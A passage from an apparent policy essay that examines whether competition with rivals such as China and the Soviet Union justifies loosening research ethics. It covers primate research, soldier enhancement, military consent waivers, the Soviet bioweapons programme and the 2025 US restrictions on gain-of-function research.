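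Since then the US government has begun to withdraw from the field. In April 2025 the NIH said it intended to reduce the use of animals in the research it funds, and in July it stopped issuing funding calls exclusively for animal studies, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. The Transmitter's *What if nonhuman primate research goes away?* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has closed its monkey programme. The NIH also asked Oregon's primate centre to consider becoming an animal sanctuary, and in February 2026 the university that runs it voted to negotiate. More than 10,000 Oregonians, including the governor, had joined a campaign by the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine to close the centre.

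The Oregon centre had also been helping a Californian team to make a macaque with a variant of CHD8, a gene linked to autism. The work began in 2020, and the first such monkey was born in September 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Autism research involving monkeys contends with uphill battle* (2026). So American rules allow this research, but it is slow and may now run out of money and facilities.

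In this field, people use the competition argument mostly to resist new limits. The RealClearHealth opinion piece *Congress Should Put Children First on Research Funding* (2026) warns that if the United States restricts primate research, innovation will go to China. In 2021 The Economist called it "strategically foolish" to let China forge ahead in brain science without a comparable programme, according to EARA's *The Economist on monkeys in neuroscience research*. Washington has not been consistent. HHS, which launched Operation TrialBlazer because it feared losing early research to China, also oversees the NIH and the CDC.

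### Nikos Logothetis

The best-known scientist to make the move is Nikos Logothetis, who directed a department at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany, and studied cognition by recording from monkeys' brains. An animal rights activist took a job in his laboratory and secretly filmed about 100 hours of work over six months. German television showed some of the footage in September 2014. In one scene a monkey vomits, apparently because inserting electrodes had damaged blood vessels in its brain. About 800 people protested outside the laboratory, and Logothetis and his family received death threats, according to The Economist's account in Law in Action's *The Necessity of the Evil*.

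In spring 2015 Nikos Logothetis announced that he would stop experimenting on monkeys and use only rodents. His institute's press release, *Forschungsausrichtung von Nikos Logothetis am Max-Planck-Institut für biologische Kybernetik*, said that he had decided for personal reasons and that primates remained indispensable for research on cognition. The University of Tübingen's *Solidarity with Neuroscientist Professor Nikos* (2015) blamed militant activists, and more than 2,000 scientists signed a statement supporting him within 48 hours. Logothetis mentioned a lack of support from his institution, according to Research Professional News, which also reported that the Max Planck Society would continue to fund primate research.

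*World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China* (2020), published by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research, says that the authorities had found no serious violations of animal care rules. In 2018 prosecutors nevertheless sought a penalty order against Logothetis for allegedly breaking animal welfare law. He appealed, and a court dismissed the case that December, shortly before the scheduled hearing. By then the Max Planck Society had restricted his department, and scientists protested in an *Open Letter Regarding the Max Planck Society’s Actions* (2018).

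Logothetis announced his move to Shanghai in January 2020. He now heads the International Center for Primate Brain Research there, which he set up with Poo, according to *Prof. Nikos Logothetis from Center for Excellence in Brain Science* (2026), a notice from CEBSIT, the Chinese centre that employs him. His team joined him in 2021, according to the same notice. In 2020 he praised the Chinese groups working with CRISPR, the planned space for as many as 6,000 primates, and the greater acceptance of such research by officials and the public. In 2026 he said it was easier to assemble a multidisciplinary team in China than in the West.

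He had done his experiments legally in Germany for years, and none of these reasons was a ban on them. His employer was still willing to fund primate research by others. The prosecution hurt him, and a clearer law might have spared him that. But the film and the threats came first, and he had stopped experimenting on monkeys three years before the case. Looser animal welfare rules would not have stopped people from protesting, and might have given them more to film. Premise 3 therefore fails for this move. Better protection against threats and more support from his employer might have kept him in Germany, and neither requires treating monkeys worse.

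### What the lead has produced

The French neuroscientist Erwan Bezard, who has long worked partly in Beijing, said in 2018 that about 95% of papers using transgenic monkeys came from China, according to Scientific American's *Engineering a Biomedical Revolution in China*.

The medical benefits are much harder to find. In 2019 Hennebold complained that Chinese teams had published "very little follow-up" on what the mutations meant for disease or treatment. According to The Hastings Center, macaques that carried an autism-linked gene repeated movements, reacted more strongly to stress, socialised less and passed the genetic change on to some of their offspring. This does not show that they have anything like human autism. Ji himself has warned that disabling one gene does not guarantee a human-like disease.

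Later reviews are not much more encouraging. Scientists reported the first monkeys with CRISPR mutations for Duchenne muscular dystrophy in 2015. Eleven years later, *Gene Editing Strategies for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* still lists ethics, high costs and limited data on symptoms as obstacles to using the monkeys in drug development. *Establishment of a Common Marmoset Lineage Carrying a Frameshift Mutation in SETD1A* describes the first line of primates bred with a mutation that raises the risk of schizophrenia in people, but researchers have yet to work out how the mutation affects the animals.

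No approved treatment seems to have come from an edited or cloned monkey. This is weak evidence that none will, since macaques take three or four years to mature and drugs often take more than a decade to develop. Still, while premise 2 holds for papers and facilities, it remains unproven for medicine, so a government that loosened its rules today would do so before any medical benefit had appeared.

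Access is also a concern. Michael Platt, a brain scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, feared that Americans would lose both the monkeys and the expertise, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Genetically engineered monkeys?*. Poo says he will share his animals, but major airlines no longer carry primates as cargo, so foreign scientists have to go to Shanghai to study them. Many seem willing to go, and in September 2025 scientists from around the world met there to launch a 25-year project to map primate brains, according to *Science*'s *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* (2025).

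### How loose the Chinese rules are

Slashdot's *China Pushes Boundaries With Animal Testing to Win Global Biotech Race* excerpts an October 2025 Bloomberg article reporting that editing the genes of large animals "faces scant regulation in China". Scientists who work there give a more mixed account. Du Yanan, a biomedical engineer who returned to Beijing in 2010, found researchers killing laboratory animals without humane procedures. A national standard for laboratory animal institutions took effect in 2014. By 2016, AAALAC International, a non-profit that inspects animal care, had accredited about 60 Chinese programmes, up from one in 2006. Du still considered practice uneven, especially in remote regions.

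Robert Desimone, who heads a brain research institute at MIT, went further. He told The Atlantic in 2018 that the situation in China was "changing radically", as Symons recounts in *Is China raising its animal ethics standards?*. Scientists at a government institute in Shenzhen had to submit their projects to a committee modelled on the American ones. Desimone's institute had helped to found the monkey centre in Shenzhen, so he had an interest in its reputation. An institution's own committee can also fail, as Xinhua Hospital's did. But Ji Dai, a neuroscientist in Shenzhen, also told *Science* in 2022 that Chinese policies on handling animals were getting stricter.

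Competition is part of the cause. Leading journals ask for proof of ethical approval, so Chinese scientists who want to publish in them have a reason to raise their standards. In its index, the charity World Animal Protection gives the United States a C and China a D for protecting research animals, according to ChinaTalk. Premise 1 is therefore true of monkeys, though by this measure the two countries are one grade apart.

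The charge of ethics dumping depends on that gap. After Logothetis announced his move, the campaign group PETA asked the *Journal of Neurophysiology* to reject his Chinese research as ethics dumping. According to Speaking of Research (2020), the editor replied that the journal applied the same ethical criteria to authors everywhere. Speaking of Research also argued that work done with local ethical approval can't count as ethics dumping. That reading is too narrow, because Schroeder and colleagues define ethics dumping by what the scientist's home country would allow, and they include harm to animals.

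The accusation fits Logothetis badly even on the wider definition, because Germany had permitted his recordings from monkeys. PETA's own article, *German Experimenter Dumps Ethics, Will Test on Live Monkey Brains in China*, by Toliver, says Logothetis moved "to dodge public scrutiny", which is different from escaping a law. The charge would be stronger against a Western partner in an experiment that a committee at home would refuse. In 2019 Chinese scientists and a partner at the University of North Carolina reported that they had put a human gene for brain development into macaques, and other scientists raised ethical objections (Hou, *Monkeys Genetically Edited to Mimic Human Brain Development*). It is unknown whether an American committee would have refused the experiment. PETA also cites speculation that Volkswagen tested inhaled fumes on monkeys in the United States because Germany would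 not have approved it. If that is true, the United States would have had the looser rules.

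## Genetic and medical enhancement of soldiers

Scientists mostly edit monkeys' genes to study disease, but some American officials fear that China will use the same tools to make better soldiers. Duckworth and Prabhala expect public demands for oversight to slow the United States down while the Russian and Chinese militaries invest in human enhancement. A country whose army falls behind could lose a war, which is worse than the loss of jobs and patents from running fewer drug trials than a rival. If competition can ever justify looser limits on experiments, it should do so for military research.

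### Ratcliffe's claim

On 3 December 2020 the US director of national intelligence, John Ratcliffe, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that China had run tests on soldiers "in hope of developing soldiers with biologically enhanced capabilities". He added, "There are no ethical boundaries to Beijing's pursuit of power."

Ratcliffe had access to secret intelligence, so the claim deserves some weight. But he published no evidence and did not say what the treatment was, how many soldiers received it or whether they had agreed. The Debrief's *China May Have Conducted Human Testing to Create Biologically Enhanced Soldiers* reports that his article argued China was the greatest threat to the United States. The sentence about soldiers was one of many charges in it.

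News reports later added gene editing to the story. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, NBC speculated that the tests might involve CRISPR, citing a 2019 paper by two American experts on China. Futurism, a technology news site, then reported that Ratcliffe had said China was using CRISPR on its troops, although the sentence it quoted mentions no technique. Futurism also repeated NBC's caution that such enhancement was probably still beyond the best laboratories.

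"Biologically enhanced" can describe minor measures. Brown (2024), in *The Ethical and Legal Significance of Super Soldiers*, reports that a conference on the subject opened by asking what a super soldier is and whether any already exist. The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) counts vaccines, malaria tablets and slow-release caffeine as augmentation. If Chinese doctors had tested a stay-awake pill on willing soldiers, Ratcliffe's sentence would be true, but China would have done nothing that Western armies forbid. Without the details he left out, his claim can't establish premise 1, that China's protections are weaker.

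### What the Chinese sources show

The paper NBC cited was *China's Military Biotech Frontier* (2019), by Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the security consultant Wilson VornDick. The paper collects Chinese military writing on biology. In 2010 a professor at a military medical university published a book, *War for Biological Dominance*. In 2015 He Fuchu, a general who then led the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, predicted that biotechnology would become the new "strategic commanding heights" of defence. Much of this writing is about weapons and the future of war in general.

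The text closest to Ratcliffe's claim is a 2016 doctoral dissertation from the same academy. It named CRISPR as one of three main technologies for making troops more effective and urged China to seize the initiative. But Defense One's *Weaponizing Biotech* (2019), also by Kania and VornDick, explains that the dissertation's supporting research examined the other two, modafinil (a drug that keeps people awake) and magnetic stimulation of the brain. The dissertation argued for CRISPR based on its potential.

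Since 2016 the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, has funded projects on military brain science and human performance enhancement. Chinese military institutions were also involved in five of the 14 CRISPR trials that Kania and VornDick found in the country. These trials mainly explored cancer treatments, so they show that military doctors know how to use CRISPR, but not whether anyone has used it on healthy soldiers. Kania and VornDick called gene editing for the battlefield "only a hypothetical possibility".

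They also noticed that Chinese military researchers closely follow American programmes, especially those of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Chinese officers cite American research as a reason to invest, and Americans cite the officers' writings for the same purpose. The CIA's fear of Soviet truth drugs similarly grew from reports of Soviet interest in them.

Later US government statements are alarming but add little public evidence about enhancement. In December 2021 the Commerce Department restricted exports to the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, accusing it of supporting military uses of biotechnology, including "purported brain-control weaponry", which is not soldier enhancement. *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, the main report of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, was published in April 2025 after two years of work that included classified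 material. Its executive summary warns that drone warfare "will seem quaint" beside genetically enhanced Chinese super-soldiers, but describes them as something a rival could create and gives no example.

The public record shows Chinese interest, funding and some research on drugs and brain stimulation, but no known case of a gene-edited soldier. Premise 2 holds only if China has gained an advantage from weaker protections, and so far nobody has publicly identified one.

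### Whether gene editing could make a better soldier

Most traits an army would want, such as endurance, intelligence and calm under stress, depend on many genes as well as on upbringing and training. Geneticists have linked about 12,000 places in the genome to height, the best-studied of these complex traits, and most have tiny effects. If each useful edit added a millimetre, a gain of five centimetres would take 50 edits. If each edit carried a 1% chance of a harmful mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 40%. Scientists often don't know which letter of DNA at a given place causes the effect, so some of those edits would do nothing.

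A few single genes have large effects, and they are the best case for enhancement. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, who won seven Olympic medals, had inherited a mutation that gave him unusually many oxygen-carrying red blood cells. Chinese scientists have produced unusually muscular dogs by disabling one gene, and Kania and VornDick mention their possible use in policing. But these changes have drawbacks. Extra red cells thicken the blood, and people born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), a joint British and German study, warns more generally that improving endurance might damage a soldier's ability to think clearly.

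An army could try to make such a change in adults by somatic editing. The nearest existing treatment is the CRISPR therapy for sickle cell disease, which American regulators approved in 2023. Doctors take blood-forming cells from the patient, edit them, destroy the cells left in the bone marrow with chemotherapy and return the edited ones. The chemotherapy can cause infertility, and the patient spends weeks in hospital. Those burdens may be worth accepting for someone with a painful, life-shortening disease, but they are far too great for a healthy 20-year-old. Editing muscles throughout the body would probably require high doses of virus, which Mei's death in Shanghai showed to be dangerous.

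Heritable editing avoids the problem of reaching cells in an adult but takes a generation. A child conceived in 2027 would turn 18 in about 2045, and by then soldiers might need different abilities. The commission notes that China wants a "world-class military" by 2049, so an edited child could in theory serve in it. The delay supports both sides of the argument, because a government that discovered a rival's programme late could not catch up quickly, but the rival would not know for many years whether its edits had worked and would have to raise the children in the meantime.

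A state that tolerated injuries might still learn faster than one that didn't. But it would be experimenting on its own trained soldiers, whom its army needs in good health. In the two-state model, the domestic loss from loosening, *c*, would then include lost military strength as well as harm to the subjects. For gene editing, the advantage over the rival, *a*, is still close to zero.

The British and German planners classed both kinds of genetic modification as having great potential but low maturity. They expected better results sooner from individually tailored sleep, nutrition and training, which they thought could bring large gains at low cost and with little ethical risk. Improving soldiers' sleep does not require a country to relax its research ethics.

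### Three official answers

France, Britain, Germany and the United States have all considered how to respond to rivals with fewer scruples. The French committee has 18 civilian and military members and advises the defence minister. Its opinion became public on 4 December 2020, the day after Ratcliffe's article. The British–German study, published in May 2021, came from planning offices in the two defence ministries and is not official policy. The American commission addressed its recommendations mainly to Congress.

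| | French committee | British–German study | US commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | Open research, and tested drugs, implants or surgery that meet a military need | Use of mature methods now, and preparation for genetic and brain technologies | Development within principles that the Pentagon would write |
| Rules out | Genetic changes, untested treatments, loss of free will when firing, and anything that prevents a return to civilian life | No technology outright, though use must not undermine national values | Biological weapons, with heritable treatments left for the Pentagon to consider |
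| Consent | Required in principle, with defined exceptions | An unresolved legal problem | A question for the new principles |

The French committee accepted much of the competition argument, writing that research "must not be inhibited" because French forces might fall behind, even behind their allies. But it found "no possible justification, whatever the circumstances" for departing from the Civil Code's rules on genetic modification. It also said commanders could not use a soldier's duty to risk death to justify an untested enhancement. The title of Bourgois (2021), *Yes to Iron Man, No to Spiderman!*, comes from the slogan that summed up the policy. France would consider better equipment for soldiers but would not alter their genes.

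That position has two weak points. First, the committee's guideline covers any genetic practice for augmentation, but the article it relies on mainly concerns eugenic selection, cloning and changes to descendants. The article therefore supports a ban on heritable editing better than a ban on editing one adult's muscles. Second, the ban gave up little, because the committee looked only about ten years ahead and useful genetic enhancement was unlikely in that time. The ban will face a harder test if somebody shows that a genetic enhancement works. Florence Parly, then the defence minister, said that France was not developing invasive augmentations but that the opinion "isn't set in stone", according to IFLScience's *Ethics Report Gives France Permission To Create Augmented Soldiers*.

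The British and German planners went furthest towards the competition argument. Their foreword states as fact that potential adversaries "will not be governed by the same ethical and legal considerations". They thought national interest might ultimately dictate the use of augmentation, and that governments should decide, treating the views of ethicists and the public as important. *MOD's Universal Soldier* (2021), a blog post from Britain's Strategic Command, compared augmentation to cyber warfare and suggested that falling behind could be even more dangerous.

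The planners also wanted to preserve "the values and freedoms that underpin our way of life", but they did not say which uses those values would exclude, so it is hard to tell when a government following their advice would stop. They also said that the best protection against an augmented enemy might not involve augmentation, which weakens premise 3. If an enemy's soldiers could march all night, better sensors or drones might be a more useful response than soldiers who could do the same.

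The American commission used alarming language but made a rather cautious recommendation. It wanted the United States to develop military biotechnology "before the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] advances them without ethical constraints", but also wrote that the country "should not try to out-China China". It proposed at least $15 billion of public money over five years, simpler regulation of familiar products and restrictions on Chinese access to American research. For the military, NSCEB's *Define Department of Defense Principles for Ethical Use of Biotechnology* recommends principles on informed consent, reversibility and heritable treatments, modelled on those the Pentagon had adopted for artificial intelligence. The commission argued that clear boundaries would help useful research proceed within them.

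Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill told the Pentagon to write guidelines on the "ethical and responsible" development of biotechnology, and that the House committee's bill had similar language. Neither bill specified what the guidelines should forbid. The final act for fiscal 2026 contained 17 provisions supported by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), according to With Honor Action, a group that backs veterans in politics. They included limits on buying from certain Chinese-linked companies and a requirement to appoint senior officials for biotechnology. INSS's *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA*, from the National Defense University, still treated the ethics of military biotechnology as a largely new subject. In June 2026 NSCEB (2026)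 welcomed further provisions in the Senate committee's next defence bill and said that the Pentagon now ranked biotechnology with artificial intelligence and quantum technology.

### The Gulf War waiver

The United States has already loosened consent rules for its troops once because it feared an enemy without scruples. Iraq had used nerve agents against Iran and Iraqi Kurds, and in 1990 American commanders preparing to drive it out of Kuwait expected their troops to face these weapons. One nerve agent, soman, can take only minutes to permanently disable an enzyme that nerves need to switch off their signals, so an antidote given afterwards may come too late.

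Pyridostigmine bromide, which doctors had prescribed since the 1950s for the muscle disease myasthenia gravis, offered some protection against soman. It occupies part of the enzyme for a few hours, so soman cannot attack that part, which works again once the drug wears off. Animal tests suggested that soldiers who took it beforehand would respond better to the antidotes. The FDA had not approved it for this purpose, and researchers could not ethically prove that it worked, because they would have had to expose people to soman.

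Each soldier would therefore normally have had to consent. The Pentagon replied that it could not let individuals refuse protection, because a soldier who collapsed would endanger the whole unit. On 21 December 1990 the FDA issued a rule allowing its commissioner to waive consent when combat made obtaining it "not feasible". The agency granted waivers for pyridostigmine and for an experimental vaccine against botulinum toxin, which American officials feared Iraq would use. A soldier sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1991.

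About 250,000 American troops took at least some pyridostigmine. Iraq did not attack them with nerve agents, so nobody learned whether the drug would have saved lives. Commanders ended up making the botulinum vaccine voluntary, and about 8,000 people accepted it, so obtaining consent had been feasible for at least that product.

The FDA had attached conditions to the waivers, including written information for the troops. It later found that the Pentagon had not distributed the pyridostigmine leaflets properly and had kept poor records of who took the drug. The poor records made it harder to determine whether the drug had caused the lasting fatigue, pain and memory problems that many veterans developed. A federal advisory committee concluded in 2008 that pyridostigmine was one of the causes, while the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, had found too little evidence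 to decide.

Congress responded in 1998 with a law that lets only the president waive consent, in writing, when the military wants to give troops an investigational drug for a particular operation. In 1999 the FDA revoked its 1990 rule on such waivers. No president is known to have used the power.

A dispute over the anthrax vaccine soon tested the new law. In 1998 the Pentagon began compulsory vaccination against anthrax, which Iraq had admitted turning into a weapon. The FDA had licensed the vaccine in 1970, but opponents said the licence did not cover inhaled anthrax, the form a weapon would cause. Hundreds of soldiers refused the injections, and many faced punishment. In December 2003 a federal judge, Emmet Sullivan, agreed with the opponents and held that the government could not make soldiers "serve as guinea pigs for experimental drugs" without their consent or a presidential waiver.

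The FDA declared the vaccine effective against inhaled anthrax eight days later. Sullivan threw out that decision in 2004 because the agency had not properly consulted the public. Vaccination became voluntary, and about half of soldiers refused it. After the FDA repeated the process, the Pentagon resumed compulsory vaccination for troops in high-risk areas, and the courts accepted it.

The case partly supports the Pentagon's argument, because half-vaccinated units would have been vulnerable to an anthrax attack. Premise 1 was also true of Iraq, whose government had gassed its own citizens. But the danger came from Iraq's weapons, and weaker protections had not given Iraq a lead in medical research. The waiver is therefore poor evidence that loosening research rules would win back a scientific advantage.

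In 2002 the FDA also adopted a slower solution, allowing approval based on animal evidence when testing a drug's effectiveness in people would be unethical, provided that human studies showed the drug was safe enough. In 2003 pyridostigmine became the first drug approved this way, for military use against soman. The rule changed what counted as proof of effectiveness, but it required regulators to examine the evidence before commanders could compel anyone to take the drug.

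### Consent under orders

FDA approval matters more for soldiers than for civilians because a commander can order a soldier to take an approved drug that a civilian could refuse. The French committee defended some compulsion of this kind, citing vaccines and malaria treatment, and worried about units where only some members were augmented. It still required commanders to tell soldiers the risks, even when overriding their consent.

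Soldiers may feel unable to refuse augmentation even when they have the right to. The British and German planners observed that people trained to follow orders tend to put orders ahead of their own interests, and asked whether someone who refused augmentation would be guilty of disobeying a lawful command. The junior researchers who gave eggs to Hwang Woo-suk depended on him for their careers, but they did not risk a court-martial by refusing. The French committee described the "implicit coercion" that unaugmented soldiers may feel when their team sees them as a burden. A military doctor who might advise soldiers to refuse also advises their commander.

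The case for letting officers order soldiers to take an experimental drug has some force when the drug is meant to protect them from an immediate threat, since officers can already order them to face far greater dangers, such as attacking a defended hill. The case is much weaker when the purpose is to find out whether an enhancement works, because the danger then comes from the soldiers' own side, the benefit may go to later soldiers, and the effects can last long after they leave the army. The French committee accordingly asked for reversible augmentations and for medical follow-up into civilian life.

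Soldiers can make real choices about enhancement when the army lets them. During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, 37% of French air force pilots did not take the available slow-release caffeine, although they were flying at night. The French committee thought that such refusals did no harm to operations, since many pilots could manage without it. Researchers have also begun asking serving personnel for their views. Bielefeld University's *New paper by Sebastian Sattler on ethical principles concerning human augmentation* describes nine focus groups and a survey of 43 people that tested nine proposed principles, including informed consent. The survey is too small to show what soldiers in general would accept, but most governments have yet to ask soldiers, who are the people enhancement would put at risk.

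## Biological weapons after the American renunciation of 1969

No one has publicly shown that China enhances its soldiers in ways that Western armies forbid, but with biological weapons a rival did cheat. The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 promising to have none, but secretly ran what FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind. If restraint towards a cheat is foolish, this case should show it.

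### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

The American programme began during the Second World War and later drew on data the United States had obtained from Unit 731. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the country would renounce biological weapons and confine its research to defence. He extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970. No treaty required this, and Nixon did not make it conditional on Soviet actions.

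Nixon's decision was partly political. Thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah in 1968 after a nerve agent trial, and protesters were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The review that Nixon ordered also produced military reasons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can spread to the side that releases them, so a commander could not count on them. The United States could also use nuclear weapons to deter or answer a biological attack. The speechwriter William Safire recalled Nixon saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

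The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of retaliating in kind, and some critics dispute the claim that the weapons were useless. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history by Ed Regis, describes Nixon as ending the programme just when it had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years. If so, the United States gave up more than its officials admitted.

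However, that objection can also support the opposite conclusion, because biological weapons are cheap compared with nuclear ones. The more effective they were, the more useful they were to states that could not afford a nuclear arsenal, and the more the United States stood to lose if they spread. Since it already had nuclear weapons, the United States had good reason to discourage a cheaper deterrent.

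### What the treaty banned and what it left out

Britain, which had already dropped its own programme, proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. Negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together, and the Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. They may hold dangerous microbes for protective or other peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory is legal can depend on the purpose of its work.

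American and Soviet negotiators removed two important provisions from the British draft, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a statement to Congress by a historian of the programme. One would have banned research on the weapons, and the other would have allowed on-site inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

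In the two-state model, a pact to stay strict works only if each side can check on the other, and the Biological Weapons Convention provided no way to do so. Signing it was still reasonable for the United States, which had already given up the weapons and so lost nothing more by signing. Later attempts to add verification failed. After six years of talks on a verification protocol, the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

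### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its offensive biological weapons programme. The programme dated from 1928, when no other country had one, so competition does not explain how it started. Over some 65 years it involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. After 1972 it had 40 to 50 research and production sites, spread among three ministries and Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as civilian. At least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of weapons material within a year of an order.

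The first public clue was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, but some American scientists found the meat story plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to give up the weapons. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team that mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound.

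Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only from people who had worked in it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main institutes, defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for more than 14 years. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times to close the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, but Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents prove he knew about it.

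Yeltsin promised to abolish the biological weapons programme Russia had inherited from the Soviet Union, but left the same officers in charge. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let outsiders visit its military sites, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Western aid helped convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry laboratories to civilian work, and little of the Soviet programme seems to have spread to other countries. The three main military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

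### Soviet suspicions of the Americans

Many Soviet officials seem to have thought that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. He changed his mind after joining a Soviet inspection of American sites in December 1991 and finding no weapons programme.

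American agencies had encouraged this suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they also used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

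How much this deception mattered is uncertain. Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn (2012), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, thought the false stories might have caused the Soviet Union to expand its work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). By 2014, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg had concluded that the deception did not influence the decision to break the treaty. The available Central Committee papers never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, at least 14 years after that decision. Both views could be right, since Moscow could have decided to cheat for its own reasons and then expanded its anthrax work because of the false stories.

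Soviet intelligence never found a secret American biological weapons programme after the 1969 renunciation, because there wasn't one. Soviet officials who justified their work by American cheating were relying on a false version of premise 1, much as the CIA had when it looked for a Soviet truth drug.

### What each side gained and lost

According to the publisher's description of the 2012 history, the Soviet research cost billions of rubles and "added nothing to the country's security". By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, but almost two decades of genetic engineering had not changed what was in the stockpile. Soviet bombers could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe. Alibek claimed that the Soviet Union had also prepared long-range missiles to carry germs, but Leitenberg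 and his colleagues found no evidence of a warhead for this purpose.

The weapons also could not deter anyone while they were secret. They would have been useful only in a war, probably one in which both sides were already considering nuclear weapons. The people they are known to have killed were Soviet citizens.

The United States did run a risk. If war had broken out in Europe in the 1980s, NATO troops might have faced weapons whose existence their governments had not confirmed. The risk was not necessarily small just because the war never came. But American germ weapons would not have made those troops any safer from Soviet ones. Vaccines, protective equipment and better intelligence might have, and both Nixon's decision and the convention allowed all three. The United States also still had nuclear and chemical weapons for retaliation.

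The United States and Britain had their clearest chance to restart their biological weapons programmes in 1990, when they knew that the Soviet Union had been cheating on the treaty for years. They demanded that it close its programme, and neither restarted its own. The treaty strengthened their demand, because without it the Soviet Union would have been breaking no promise. Premise 1 was true of the Soviet Union, which ignored a limit that the United States kept. Premise 2 was at best weakly true, and premise 3 was false, since rearming would not have removed the danger.

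### How far the lesson carries over to medicine

The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons were worth having, whereas a limit on medical research can delay a treatment that patients need. In the terms of the model, *a* was small for biological weapons, and it might not be for a gene therapy. The United States also had nuclear weapons as a substitute. And Nixon gave up a product while leaving most research alone, whereas consent rules and limits on risk affect how scientists may do the research itself. The failure of a Soviet weapon that nobody used will do little to persuade someone who thinks that a rival's lax rules are producing cures.

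Other differences make restraint easier in medicine. Americans can benefit from a rival's new drug, but a Soviet germ weapon offered them no such benefit. Companies also have to disclose medical advances to earn money from them, because regulators and buyers want to see the evidence, whereas the Soviet Union could hide its weapons programme for years.

### The 2025 order on dangerous pathogen research

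The United States recently faced weaker oversight abroad in a related field, gain-of-function research. Scientists in this field change a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful or help it spread, often to predict how it could evolve or to prepare vaccines. An accident could start an epidemic. *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an executive order President Donald Trump signed on 5 May, blamed the previous administration for funding life-science research in China and other countries where nobody could reasonably expect biosafety rules to be enforced.

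That is premise 1. Trump ordered agencies to stop paying for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and wherever oversight fell short of American standards. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) named China and Iran. The order also suspended federally funded work of this kind in the United States until a new policy was ready, whereas a believer in the competition argument might have concluded that American laboratories needed more freedom.

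The NIH responded quickly with a June 2025 notice, quoted on the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* page, that it would end its support for such projects in the countries affected, including collaborations that involved no American money, and suspend the rest. The order had allowed 120 days for a new policy, but the government released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late.

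| Type of research | Federal funding under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, in any country | None |
| Research that might turn out to be of that kind | Only after an independent board has reviewed it |
| Any life-science research in a country of concern, or with a listed institution or person abroad | None |
| Potentially threatening research in other countries with inadequate oversight | Only after officials assess the threat and the institution's ability to supervise it |

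The policy in the third row is broader than Trump's order, which cut off funding for other life-science research in countries of concern only if the research could reasonably pose a threat. Read literally, the policy would also deny funding to a harmless study of rice in Beijing, however well the laboratory was supervised. For China, the rule therefore depends on the country rather than the quality of its oversight, which makes it a measure of national rivalry as well as of safety.

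In the United States, researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the ban. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Universities that take federal money must also report relevant research funded by others. Stopping privately funded work altogether would require a new law.

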